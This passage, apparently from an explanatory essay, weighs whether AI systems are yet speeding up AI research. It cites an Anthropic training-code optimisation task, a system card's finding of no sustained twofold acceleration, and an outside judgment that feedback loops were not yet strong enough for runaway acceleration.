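None of the solver projects improves the AI doing the research. A faster SAT solver doesn't make Claude or GPT-5.6 Sol better at programming, so the AI is no more capable when it starts the next round of improvements. The feedback that Yudkowsky and Forethought discuss can occur only when AI systems improve the software behind AI.

Part of that work has a good automatic test. Anthropic asks its models to make a piece of AI training code run faster. In June 2026, it reported that the speed-up had risen from about 3-fold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026. That seventeenfold increase in eleven months is far larger than any yearly gain recorded for solvers or chess engines.

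But it describes one task, and the possible speed-up depends on how inefficient the original code was. It also doesn't mean that research goes 52 times faster. If a project spends a tenth of its time waiting for code of this kind, removing the wait makes the project only 11 percent faster. There is also no test as simple as timing code for choosing which experiments to run or deciding what the results mean.

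Anthropic's figures for its overall progress fit this explanation. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the company reported no sustained twofold acceleration. Both results are self-reported. In the same month, Cunningham and others also judged that the feedback loops were not yet strong enough for a runaway acceleration. Their judgment applies to the systems of 2026, and the training-code results suggest that it could quickly become outdated.
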